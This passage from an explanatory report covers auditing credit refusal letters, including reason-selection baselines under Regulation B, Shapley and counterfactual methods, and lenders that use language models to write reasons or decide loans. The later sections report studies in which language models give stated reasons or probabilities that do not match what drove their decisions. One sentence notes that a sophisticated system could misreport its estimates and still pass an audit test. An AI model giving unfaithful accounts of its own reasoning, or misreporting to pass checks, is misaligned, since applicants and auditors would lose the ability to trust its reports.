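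The 90 are a poor substitute because staff chose them. Suppose the model predicted that 18 of them would default and only 9 did. The model may overestimate the risk for people with low scores, or staff may have picked the safest of them. An auditor can't tell which from the repayment figures alone.

Overrides also distort the results above the cut-off. Suppose the model correctly predicts an average default rate of 5% for the 5,400 people who passed, so 270 of them would default. Staff refuse 180, including 45 who would have defaulted. The lender then sees 225 defaults among 5,220 borrowers, or 4.3%, and may conclude that the model overestimates risk. The FDIC warns that human judgment of this kind can seriously compromise model validation.

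Model builders try to make up for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants with reject inference, which means making assumptions about how those applicants would have performed. According to the FDIC, a typical sample for building a model includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Because the outcomes for the rejected applicants are estimates, they can't be used to verify a model, though including them may improve it.

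A lender can also benchmark the score by comparing it with another prediction, such as a credit bureau's. This works before any loan has had time to go bad, and it covers refused applicants too. But if the two predictions differ, the lender doesn't know which is wrong.

The most direct test would be to lend to a random sample of people below the cut-off and see who repaid. The FDIC considers this too expensive and potentially harmful if the only purpose is to improve a model. A lender that lowers its cut-off for business reasons gets some of the same evidence anyway. If the invented lender lowered its cut-off to 570, it would learn within a couple of years how borrowers who scored 570 to 599 repay. Until then, an auditor can report on calibration above 600 but has little basis for judging whether 571 accurately measured the woman's risk.

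## Comparing stated reasons with scores and decisions

A refusal letter states only which factors lowered the score, so it can be accurate even when the score misestimates risk. Different methods can produce different reasons from the same score, and US law accepts more than one method. If an auditor's reasons differ from those in the letter, the auditor has to determine whether the letter is wrong or based on another lawful method.

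At the invented lender, this affects only the 3,510 letters that followed from a low score.

### How lenders produce reasons

On a scorecard, the software subtracts the applicant's points for each factor from the baseline points and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. For the woman who scored 571, one of these was length of employment.

A machine-learning model doesn't award separate points, so the lender needs some other way of dividing the score among the factors. A popular choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted it to refusal letters at the bank Wells Fargo. The software starts with the baseline applicant and swaps in the real applicant's values one factor at a time,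 noting how much the score changes at each step. Because the change can depend on which factors it has already swapped, it repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For factor *k* out of *n* factors, the result is:

φ(*k*) = sum over every *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* plus *k*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*S* is any set of the other factors, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of factors in it. *v*(*S*) is the score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*.

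The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. On a scorecard the order makes no difference, so each Shapley value is the number of points the applicant lost on that factor. With four factors, the software must score 16 mixtures of the two applicants. With twenty, it must score about a million, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable.

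The averaging matters when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high card utilization (she uses a large share of her credit limits). Together the two raise her risk by 4 units, but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her file. If the software swaps in utilization before history, utilization adds nothing and history adds 4. In the opposite order, history adds nothing and utilization adds 4, so each factor gets an average of 2.

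A letter limited to two reasons would therefore cite late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting only her history or only her utilization would lower her risk by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit bureau had misreported her utilization, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision instead of the score. The software looks for a small change to the application that would have led to approval, and the letter might tell the applicant that an extra $5,000 of income would have been enough. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed this approach for European data protection law, describes the ideal explanation as the one that changes the values as little as possible. It also notes that many changes may work, and that several varied examples will often tell people more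 than the single closest one. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing methods find sufficient reasons rather than necessary ones. An extra $5,000 may be enough for approval, but it may not be the only way to get it.

A refusal letter based on a counterfactual explanation can omit the main reason for the refusal. For example, an applicant might miss the cut-off by 10 points after losing 80 on her credit history and 12 on inquiries, and making up most of the loss elsewhere. Fewer inquiries would be the easiest fix, so a counterfactual explanation might mention only those. Regulation B requires the lender to name her credit history, because it was a principal reason. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, distinguishes principal reasons, which justify a decision,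 from counterfactual explanations, which give advice about the next one.

### One applicant, two lawful baselines

The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to choose reasons from a score. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. That average can be for people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

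A man applies for a credit card from a second invented lender, whose scorecard has four factors and a cut-off of 600. A negative shortfall means he did better than the average.

| Factor | His points | Average, all applicants | Average, just above cut-off | Shortfall, all applicants | Shortfall, just above cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 90 | 120 | 165 | 30 | 75 |
| Credit history | 110 | 160 | 150 | 50 | 40 |
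| Credit inquiries | 110 | 90 | 85 | −20 | −25 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 240 | 200 | 205 | −40 | −35 |
| Total | 550 | 570 | 605 | 20 | 55 |

A rejected applicant's main problem is credit history when he is compared with all applicants (50 points short), but card utilization when he is compared with those who just passed (75 points short). If the lender gives two reasons, the choice of comparison changes only their order in the letter, which Regulation B doesn't regulate. If it gives one, the comparison group the lender chose before he applied will determine whether he pays down his cards or waits for his credit history to improve.

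The auditor can't choose between the baselines by asking which reason would have changed the decision, because the leading reason under each baseline would have changed it. Raising the applicant's credit history to the all-applicants average of 160 takes him to exactly 600, and raising his utilization to the just-passing average of 165 takes him to 625. The lender approves him at either score.

Improving the lower-ranked reason does not get him approved under either baseline. Raising utilization to the all-applicants average of 120 leaves him at 580, and raising credit history to the just-passing average of 150 leaves him at 590. He needs 140 points on utilization to pass, so raising it to the average gets him approved under the just-passing baseline but not the all-applicants one. Whether improving utilization changes the decision therefore depends on how large an improvement the auditor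 assumes.

There is a good argument for the just-passing baseline. The average applicant at this lender scores 570, so the other baseline compares the man with someone the lender would also refuse. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should lie close to the approval line, because the letter explains why the lender refused instead of approving and should show the applicant where he fell short. They note that the worked example from Wells Fargo doesn't do this. Nair and colleagues chose a reference applicant with a 1.6% risk of default, although their imaginary lender approved anyone up to 25%. A regulator writing a new rule could reasonably insist on the just-passing baseline, but an auditor applying the current rule has to accept either baseline.

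Even lenders that choose the just-passing baseline can reach different reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained a model on simulated credit files and set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They explained each refusal in a sample twice, once against 50 random applicants who had just passed and once against the 50 just-passing applicants whose files the model treated most like the refused person's. The leading reason changed for 32% of the sampled refusals. Replacing the trained model with the formula that generated the data changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason far more than the model's errors did.

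In one of the starkest cases, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had ever paid late, so late payment was her leading reason when she was compared with them. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% on average, so comparing her with that group made credit use the leading reason.

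The commentary's wording fits the random group better, because it refers to the average of people who just passed, not of a selected few. The commentary doesn't define "substantially similar", but a method that changes the leading reason for almost a third of people probably doesn't qualify.

### Four tests of the letters

Before testing, the auditor should record the lender's method, baseline and comparison group, because these determine what the letters should contain. A lender that chose a new baseline for each applicant could also choose which reason to give.

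**Was the factor an input?** The auditor compares each stated reason with the list of inputs to the model version that scored the applicant. A program can do this for every letter without querying the model. If the card lender's letter gave length of employment as a reason, that would be an error under any method, because the scorecard has no such factor. The main complication is that a phrase such as "credit history" may cover several inputs, so the lender has to supply a table showing which inputs each phrase stands for.

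In the counterfactual test, the auditor changes the stated factor to its baseline value and checks whether the score moves as claimed. For the man with 550 points, changing utilization or credit history to the baseline value raises his score. Giving him an average number of inquiries lowers it by 20 or 25 points, because he was already better than average on that factor. The auditor also checks where the factor ranks, because a trivial factor can't be a principal reason.

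His letter could therefore lead to any of these findings:

| Reason in the letter | Finding |
|---|---|
| Card utilization | Correct for a lender that uses the just-passing baseline |
| Credit history | Correct for a lender that uses the all-applicants baseline |
| Credit history, from a lender that claims to use the just-passing baseline | Probably lawful, but the software isn't following the lender's own method |
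| Debt-to-income ratio | Error, because he beat both averages |
| Length of employment | Error, because the scorecard doesn't include it |

With a machine-learning model, the auditor needs to swap in values from a real person's profile, because a set of averages may not describe anyone. Sudjianto and Burakov used observed applicants and averaged the results. Their model had six groups of inputs, so each comparison required 64 scores, and 50 comparisons required about 3,200. Recalculating the reasons in 299 letters this way would take almost a million queries. Testing only the stated factor against the same 50 people would take 50 queries per letter, plus one for the applicant's original score.

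A letter can pass this test and still mislead the applicant. The applicant with the late payment had more than 24 years of credit history, yet the age of her credit file counted against her when Sudjianto and Burakov compared her with the random group. They had built the simulation so that people with new files and high utilization were less risky than people with old ones. If her letter cited "length of credit history", she would naturally assume that hers was too short. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to say whether it was too short or too long, so the auditor couldn't call this an error.

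An auditor cannot tell from a single letter that an influential factor is never cited. Earnest's menu of reasons, for example, allegedly had no entry for some of the factors in its models. To find such omissions, the auditor counts how often each factor should have been a principal reason and compares that with how often the letters cite it.

Suppose the card lender refuses 2,000 people because of their scores. Utilization is the largest shortfall for 900 of them against the just-passing baseline, but for only 200 against the average of all applicants, which is low because most applicants do badly on utilization. If no letter mentions utilization, something is wrong whichever baseline the lender uses. If 200 letters list it first, the lender has used the all-applicant baseline. That isn't an error, but a regulator might want to know that the lender chose a baseline that makes its applicants'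 most common problem look ordinary.

The count has to cover only principal reasons, rather than every factor that influences a decision, because a factor that takes 10 points off nearly everyone's score may affect many decisions without ever being among the four largest shortfalls.

To check whether near-identical applicants get the same reasons, the auditor finds or constructs pairs of applicants with almost the same file and compares their letters. If the files, model version and baseline are all identical, different reasons are a fault. This can happen with methods such as LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model to altered copies of the application. If the software generates those copies at random without fixing the random seed, it may give different reasons each time it runs.

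Small differences between files are harder to judge. One applicant may be 41 points short on utilization and 40 on history, and another the reverse. If the lender gives only one reason, their letters will differ because of a 1-point change, but both will be correct. The model can also turn a small difference in a file into a large difference in points. Scorecards often sort a continuous value into bands, and models built from decision trees do something similar, so two people a month apart in age of credit can get noticeably different points. Nair and colleagues consider such jumps impossible to justify to an applicant, but this is a criticism of the model, and a letter that reports the jump accurately is faithful.

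Differences that follow a sensitive characteristic need more attention. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), language models judged real mortgage applications. Changing the neighborhood from white to minority led the models to add reasons that the actual lender had mostly not cited.

### Inputs that overlap

Credit files often contain several measures of the same thing, which can distort a list of reasons. Nair and colleagues explained a simulated refusal in which the model had three separate inputs for late payments. These inputs contributed 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap between the applicant and the baseline, and age of credit contributed 27%. A letter listing the four largest contributions would have given late payment as a reason three times. When Nair and colleagues treated the overlapping inputs as one factor, late payments accounted for 76% of the gap and age of credit for 30%, with small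 favorable factors offsetting the excess over 100%.

Splitting a factor into several inputs can also remove it from the letter. Suppose late payments lower an applicant's score by 60 points, spread evenly over three inputs, while four other factors lower it by 25 points each. A letter listing the top four reasons would omit late payments, although together they lowered the score more than any other factor. An auditor who followed the lender's list of inputs would find nothing wrong, so auditors should ask how the lender grouped the inputs and repeat the ranking with related ones combined.

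Overlap also complicates the counterfactual test. Card utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so changing utilization while leaving the balance and limit alone creates a file that nobody could have. The training data contained nothing like it, so the model's score for it means little. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore change all three together, but the result then no longer shows whether the letter should cite high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

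Lenders have to group factors somehow, and the commentary doesn't prescribe a grouping. An auditor can fairly report an error if a factor disappears under every grouping the lender could defend, or if the lender's phrases don't match its own groups. Any other objection to the grouping is a disagreement about method.

### Disagreement between methods and between tests

Two explanation methods can even give opposite answers about whether a factor raised or lowered a prediction. Rawal and colleagues explained one prediction from a diabetes model using both SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and their own method. The patient's glucose level mattered most in both explanations, but the patient's age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to their method. SHAP measures how the prediction changes when the age moves away from its average, whereas their method measures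 only how well the age predicts the model's output.

Auditors who can't query a lender's model often train a copy on the logged inputs and outputs and explain the copy. But different copies can give different explanations, so the lender could object that the auditor had tested her own model instead of the lender's.

Commercial tools also vary. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) built a set of credit models from real credit bureau data, gave the same set to seven technology companies, and also tried open-source tools. Some tools identified relevant information about the models' behavior, but no tool or approach did best on every task. The products have probably changed since then, but the result still shows why an auditor shouldn't accept the name of a well-known tool as evidence that the letters are accurate.

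The tests of faithfulness also give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues group the eight tests they examined by the claim each one checks. Some check whether the explanation predicts changes in the score. Others change the stated factors and check whether the score moves. The rest keep the stated factors fixed, change everything else and check whether the score stays the same.

Their example of history and utilization shows how these can conflict. Suppose a letter cites utilization, and the auditor wants to know whether it accounts for the 4 units of extra risk. The answer depends on how the model combines the two factors:

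| When the model adds the 4 units | Correct only utilization | Correct only credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors are bad | The 4 units disappear, so utilization looks decisive | The 4 units disappear, so utilization alone looks harmless |
| Either factor is bad | Nothing changes, so utilization looks irrelevant | The 4 units remain, so utilization alone looks sufficient |

All four results accurately describe the model. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a general requirement for faithfulness does not determine which test to use, and that the choice must depend on the explanation's purpose. For refusal letters, the purpose only partly determines the test. It supports a baseline near the approval line, but the researchers found competing arguments about how to divide a joint effect and left that question unresolved. An auditor who finds that a stated factor has no effect by itself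 should change it together with related factors before reporting an error.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a more direct check. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They add up the effects the explanation gives for each input and measure how closely the total matches the model's output for new cases. They tested this on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. SHAP did best on the real data, where inputs tended to depend on one another. Where inputs were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, a simpler method that records the average prediction at each value of an input.

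Existing measures of explanation quality can fail to detect explanations that researchers have deliberately damaged. In tests, a measure called infidelity did not detect a shuffled explanation. Two others, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, rated the damaged version above the intact one. A lender could therefore validate its software with a respected measure and learn very little about whether the software's reasons were right.

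Rebuilding predictions tests a method across many cases, so it suits a regulator evaluating a lender's software, but it can't establish whether a particular letter is correct. If the lender logs the contributions, an auditor can make a simpler check on each file by confirming that they add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline. For the man with 550 points, 75 + 40 − 25 − 35 equals the gap of 55. A wrong total reveals a fault in the software, but the lender may have chosen an unsuitable baseline even if the total is correct.

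### Reasons that could have changed the decision

A faithful reason may be of no practical use to the person who receives it. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measures a factor's usefulness as the share of the applicant's possible changes to it that would lead to approval. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that factor scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

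They then trained models on three public credit datasets and listed up to four factors to explain each refusal. For a simple statistical model trained on data about home equity borrowers, 77% of the lists from SHAP and 93% of those from LIME contained no factor that could have changed the decision by itself.

Those figures understate how well the methods did, because only 41% of the people refused could have won approval by changing a single factor. Another 37% would have had to change at least two, and 22% couldn't have won approval at all. No method could have given anyone in these last two groups a single factor that would have won approval. Among the 41%, SHAP listed a useful factor for a little over half, and LIME for fewer than one in five. On the largest dataset, SHAP did so for nearly three-quarters of such people.

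Some factors could change a decision in ways no applicant would guess. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, denied her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could get approval only by earning at least $581 less. A letter citing "income" would accurately reflect that model but would mislead the applicant into thinking they needed to earn more.

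The fault here lies in the model. Lenders can train a model so that more income never counts against an applicant, and Nair and colleagues argue that they should. In their simulated example, the model with this constraint ranked new applicants slightly better than the one without it.

Responsiveness also depends on what a person can do, which a credit file doesn't record. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan note that any advice of the form "change this factor" assumes, among other things, that the factor corresponds to an action. A man who needs a higher income might move to a better-paid job, but that resets his length of employment, and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise instead, his income and length of employment both increase, so he needs less extra income than he would infer from the letter.

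Another assumption is that the software can compare different kinds of changes. To find the smallest change, it needs a rule for how many months of employment are equivalent to $5,000 of income. Data on other applicants can provide a common scale, but not a measure of how hard the change would be for this applicant. The advice also assumes that the lender will still be using the same model when the applicant reapplies.

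An auditor should report responsiveness separately from errors, because US law doesn't require a stated reason to be useful to the applicant. The age of someone's oldest account may be the true reason for a refusal, and replacing it with something more useful would make the letter false. Responsiveness has more legal relevance in Europe, where the Court of Justice has suggested that companies could explain how different data would have changed the outcome.

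Cheon and colleagues propose giving explanations only to people who could win approval by changing one factor. If nothing would help, the company could withhold the explanation and notify its developers or a regulator. Regulation B gives every refused applicant a right to reasons, so a lender could not withhold them. Notifying the regulator is a better idea. In the experiments, between 0.2% and 53% of the people refused had no way to pass, depending on the dataset and the model. An auditor who can query a lender's model could estimate that lender's own figure, which would be worth knowing.

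## Auditing systems in which a language model writes the reasons

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a list of factors into a readable refusal letter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) reports that they increasingly write the explanations people get when a rule-based system turns down a request.

A company can let a conventional model or fixed rules make the decision and use a language model only to word the letter explaining it. The auditor then also has to check whether the wording matches the reasons the company's software supplied. Alternatively, the company can have the language model read the application, estimate the risk, make the decision and give the reasons. In that case there may be no separate list of reasons to compare with the letter, and the same application may get a different answer each time.

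### A conventional model decides and a language model writes

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system of the first kind and checked what it wrote. They trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications to predict default. For each applicant, their software averaged the results of SHAP and LIME and picked the four most influential factors. It then prompted a small language model with these factors, whether each one raised or lowered the risk, and the applicant's full profile.

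Pratama and Tseng then tested whether the text named only factors from the four supplied, gave the right direction for each, and mentioned the most influential one.

They report one case, that of a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The model put the chance of default at 94%. The main reason was the size of the loan, which had about three times the influence of the next factor, but the written explanation omitted it and cited the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans. Only home ownership status was a correct reason. The other three had lowered the risk according to the software's figures, and age wasn't among the four factors supplied.

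The text was fluent and correctly described the risk as high. But an applicant who received it might look for a better-paid job, even though asking for a smaller loan would probably have helped more. The applicant might also suspect discrimination, because US credit law restricts how lenders use age.

One case can show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. Pratama and Tseng acknowledge this and suggest testing several hundred texts next. They also used the worked example that came with their software rather than an applicant picked at random. Their language model, Microsoft's phi-2, has only 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a newer one might make far fewer mistakes. The case does show that a careful prompt is not enough, because the prompt stated the direction of each supplied factor and the text still got directions wrong.

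Larger models have done better on an easier task. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested three commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on loans from the lending platform LendingClub. When given the ranked factors, the models almost always returned the correct set. When they had to infer the ranking themselves, their lists generally matched the real one poorly. The models only had to return a list in a strict format, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would describe each factor correctly in a letter. But the poor match when they inferred the ranking is a good argument for never letting the language model choose the reasons.

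Pratama and Tseng recommend running their three tests on every text and sending a fixed template instead whenever a text fails one. This would have stopped the text in their example. But passing the tests shows only that the text matches the supplied factors, which may be wrong. In their system, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important factors overall but ranked them differently, and LIME's top factor ranked eleventh under SHAP.

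The factors supplied to the language model may also come from the wrong part of the process. For example, the first invented lender's staff refused a man who scored 640. A language model given the factors behind his score could write a fluent letter about his short employment, and that letter could pass all three tests.

Knockout rules cause a different problem, because an applicant may fail several at once and the explanation may mention only one. Arunkumar had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including US rules for public housing, food assistance and student aid. In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them from public housing. The explanation mentioned only the assets. The family could bring their assets under the limit, apply again and still be refused because of the home.

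In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, the person would have remained ineligible even after changing everything the explanation cited. For refusals with more than one reason, the five leading commercial models in the test cited enough for the person to have a chance of qualifying in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. When four or more reasons applied, the commercial models averaged 84%.

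US lenders must name the factor behind an automatic denial, so a denial letter that names only one of two such factors is probably incomplete. An auditor should therefore compare the letter with every knockout rule the applicant failed. Arunkumar recommends generating the explanation from the decision rules. When the prompt listed every reason, the three models tested this way cited enough of them in 95% of cases on average.

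All these tests depend on correctly identifying the factors named in a written explanation. Arunkumar used another language model for this and checked 200 explanations by hand. The two methods agreed 95% of the time on whether the explanation was adequate. If software checking the invented lender's 4,690 letters disagreed with a human reader 5% of the time, about 235 verdicts would be in doubt, which could easily exceed the number of faulty letters. A lender can avoid most of this problem by having its software log a code for each reason and print standard wording for it.

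### When the language model also decides

A language model produces an answer through calculations involving billions of parameters. If someone asks why it gave that answer, it generates more text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes those calculations. Because the model has learned from many documents about lending, it can produce plausible reasons for refusing a loan whether or not those reasons affected its answer.

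Having the model write out its reasoning before it decides helps only partly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so the reasoning did affect the answer. But the reasoning may leave out something else that affected the answer. According to Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Turpin and colleagues had already shown this in 2023.

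In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models accurately report how different factors affect their loan predictions. They had four small open models estimate each borrower's chance of repaying, and used SHAP to measure the effect of 12 numerical factors on those estimates. They also asked each model whether each factor's impact was positive, negative or neutral. When also asked for a short explanation, the models gave answers that matched the measured effects for 3, 7, 7 and 8 of the 12 factors, compared with about 4 expected from random guessing. A related loan study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), also found that models' explanations often failed to match the measured effects.

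These results are poor, but they don't show how often a refusal letter would be wrong. The researchers gave the models only the name of each factor and asked about loans in general, whereas a letter concerns one applicant. All four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and weren't very good at predicting repayment.

Rastogi tested the reasons models gave for individual choices, mostly among things like films in trivia questions rather than job applicants. Each model read several short profiles and chose one. It also named a profile it had ruled out and the fact that profile lacked, such as the date of a director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence containing the missing fact and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place.

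In one run, with three models and 387 questions, cases in which only the missing fact switched the choice to the edited profile outnumbered cases in which only the irrelevant sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. But Rastogi found no clear difference with three other models, or when the first three chose among six profiles instead of four. In the six-profile run, even the irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had ruled out than in one it hadn't mentioned. An auditor who changed only the stated factor might therefore attribute to it an effect that any edit in the same place would have had.

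Rastogi also found that about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. Auditors can check for this kind of error by comparing the letter with the application, without rerunning the system.

Some evidence supports self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, seeing the model's explanations made its behavior in other cases easier to predict. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes that would alter their own decisions. However, one way of prompting the models made their explanations more like human ones but less faithful. A strong model's stated reasons are therefore useful clues, but an auditor shouldn't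 accept them without testing.

Research on hiring offers less evidence about models' reasons. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models with paired résumés whose names suggested different races or sexes, using 24,024 paired job postings per model. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models, but the models answered only "yes" or "no", so there were no reasons to check. There seem to be no comparable tests of language models' stated reasons in insurance.

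### Stated probabilities and decisions

A lender can also have the language model output a probability of default and use it as the risk score. The auditor needs to know whether the decision follows from that number, and experiments on this have produced quite different answers.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models exam questions they could answer or skip. A correct answer earned 1 point, skipping earned nothing, and a wrong answer carried a penalty that the researchers varied. With a penalty of 10 points, answering makes sense only if the model is at least 91% confident, because 10/(1 + 10) is 0.91. The models almost never skipped, whatever the penalty. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, their choices matched their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Instructing them to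 use their confidence when choosing made almost no difference.

Smolin and Wilder got much better results from stronger models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They collected 16 outputs per case, including probabilities and decisions. They described the same cut-off in different ways. For example, acting when the probability reaches one-third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. When the choice was described as a bet, weaker models often acted only at a higher probability. The description mostly didn't affect the strongest models, and their decisions came close to following the cut-off in their instructions.

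The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because they used different tasks and mostly different models. Skipping an exam question may also be unusually hard for a system whose training rewards answering. A lender can't rely on either result to show that its own system is consistent.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't require the auditor to know the cut-off. The researchers asked each model for a diagnosis and a probability in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. They then checked whether knowing the diagnosis as well as the stated probability helped predict the patient's true condition. If it did, the diagnosis must have reflected information that the probability left out. Adding the diagnosis reduced the prediction error by about 15% on average for the weakest model, and by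 about 5% or 6% for the others.

This test needs true outcomes, which a lender has only for people it approved. Yamin and colleagues also point out that a sophisticated system could misreport its estimates and still pass.

A model's stated probabilities can agree perfectly with its decisions and still be inaccurate. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would commit to an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A lender's model could therefore look consistent if it stated a 15% risk of default for every applicant it refused, even if far fewer than 15% of those applicants would default.

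### The comparison with human decision-makers

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), an article from the law firm Debevoise, argues that for most decisions made with generative AI, companies can already match the level of explanation people expect from human decision-makers. A loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy influenced a refusal, or exactly why she doubted an applicant's extra income. The law requires only the main factors, and Debevoise sees no reason to ask more of a machine.

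Debevoise is right about the law, but the stated factors must still be the ones that led to the refusal. Debevoise supports its argument with a hypothetical résumé-scoring tool that can correctly name the two factors that mattered most. But it also concedes that if you ask a language model why it gave an answer, the reply "almost certainly won't be accurate", so the company needs another way to find out which factors mattered.

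The main objection is that fluent reasons make errors harder to notice. Pratama and Tseng warn that an ungrounded explanation can persuade people more than a correct one. Arunkumar had three language models judge explanations of refusals with several causes. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5, with little difference between explanations that would have helped the applicant and those that wouldn't. The best judge did far better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, so a reviewer's instructions matter a lot.

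Human reviewers may not catch the errors either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences, and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The experiment concerned recommendations, but a well-written reason could make people even less likely to disagree.

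Language models are easier to audit than people in one respect. An auditor can give a model the same case 20 times, changing one factor at a time, and have it decide each version with no memory of the others, which a loan officer can't do.

### Testing one application

Suppose a third invented lender has a language model read each application, estimate the probability of default, and approve or refuse the loan. The lender instructs the model to refuse if the estimate is 10% or more. The model refuses a man who has been in his job for eight months, and his refusal letter gives length of employment as the reason.

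The auditor first submits the application 20 times unchanged. The model refuses it 14 times and approves it 6 times. The outcome clearly depends partly on chance, though 20 runs only narrow the true refusal rate to between about 48% and 86%. A single replay might have returned an approval and led the auditor to suspect a fault in the records.

Some of this variation is deliberate, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Companies can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but this may not remove it completely. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities behind a model's choices varied between runs even at a temperature of 0, possibly because of how OpenAI's service works. When Rastogi ran open models with the randomness switched off, they repeated their original choice in all 1,264 checks. A lender that runs its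 own copy of a model may therefore be able to offer an exact replay when a lender that uses a vendor's service can't. Both need to log the full prompt, the model version, the settings and the raw output.

Next, the auditor changes details that shouldn't matter. She lists the applicant's debts before his employment and changes "two years" at his address to "24 months". AlMarri and colleagues also suggest replacing the names of factors with neutral labels, because they suspect that words such as "profit" influence a model's explanations regardless of the data.

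She then changes the factor named in the letter, giving him five years in his job. As a control, she restores the eight months and adds an irrelevant sentence to the same entry. Finally, she tests his debts, because 5 of the 14 refusals gave those as the main reason, while the other 9 gave length of employment. She runs each version 20 times:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
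| Unchanged | 14 |
| Same facts, different order and wording | 15 |
| Five years in the job | 4 |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the employment entry | 13 |
| Much lower debts | 13 |

Differences of one or two refusals could easily be chance, but the fall from 14 to 4 almost certainly isn't. Length of employment therefore mattered, and the man's letter gave the right reason. The letters that gave his debts as the reason came from the same model and the same application but would probably have been wrong, so whether he received an accurate reason depended on which run the lender happened to use.

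Doing all this for 299 letters would take 29,900 queries. That is still far fewer than SHAP would need, but this method tests only the factors the auditor picks.

Her last step is to compare the stated probability with the decision in each of the 20 unchanged runs:

| | Stated risk of 10% or more | Stated risk below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 11 | 3 |
| Approved | 2 | 4 |

The two disagree in 5 of 20 runs, a mismatch rate of 25%. She should also ask for the probability in a separate conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did, because a model that has already written "refuse" may give a probability that fits that answer. The separate answers will vary more, since each follows different reasoning, so she should compare averages over many runs.

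The lender could remove the mismatches by having ordinary software apply the 10% cut-off to the stated probability. Wang and colleagues tried the equivalent on their exam questions, and on the hardest exam it improved the scores of all ten models at high penalties. But the man would still get the loan in 7 runs out of 20, because the stated probability varies from run to run. To give him a more stable answer, the lender would have to average several estimates before deciding.

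## What audit results can and cannot show

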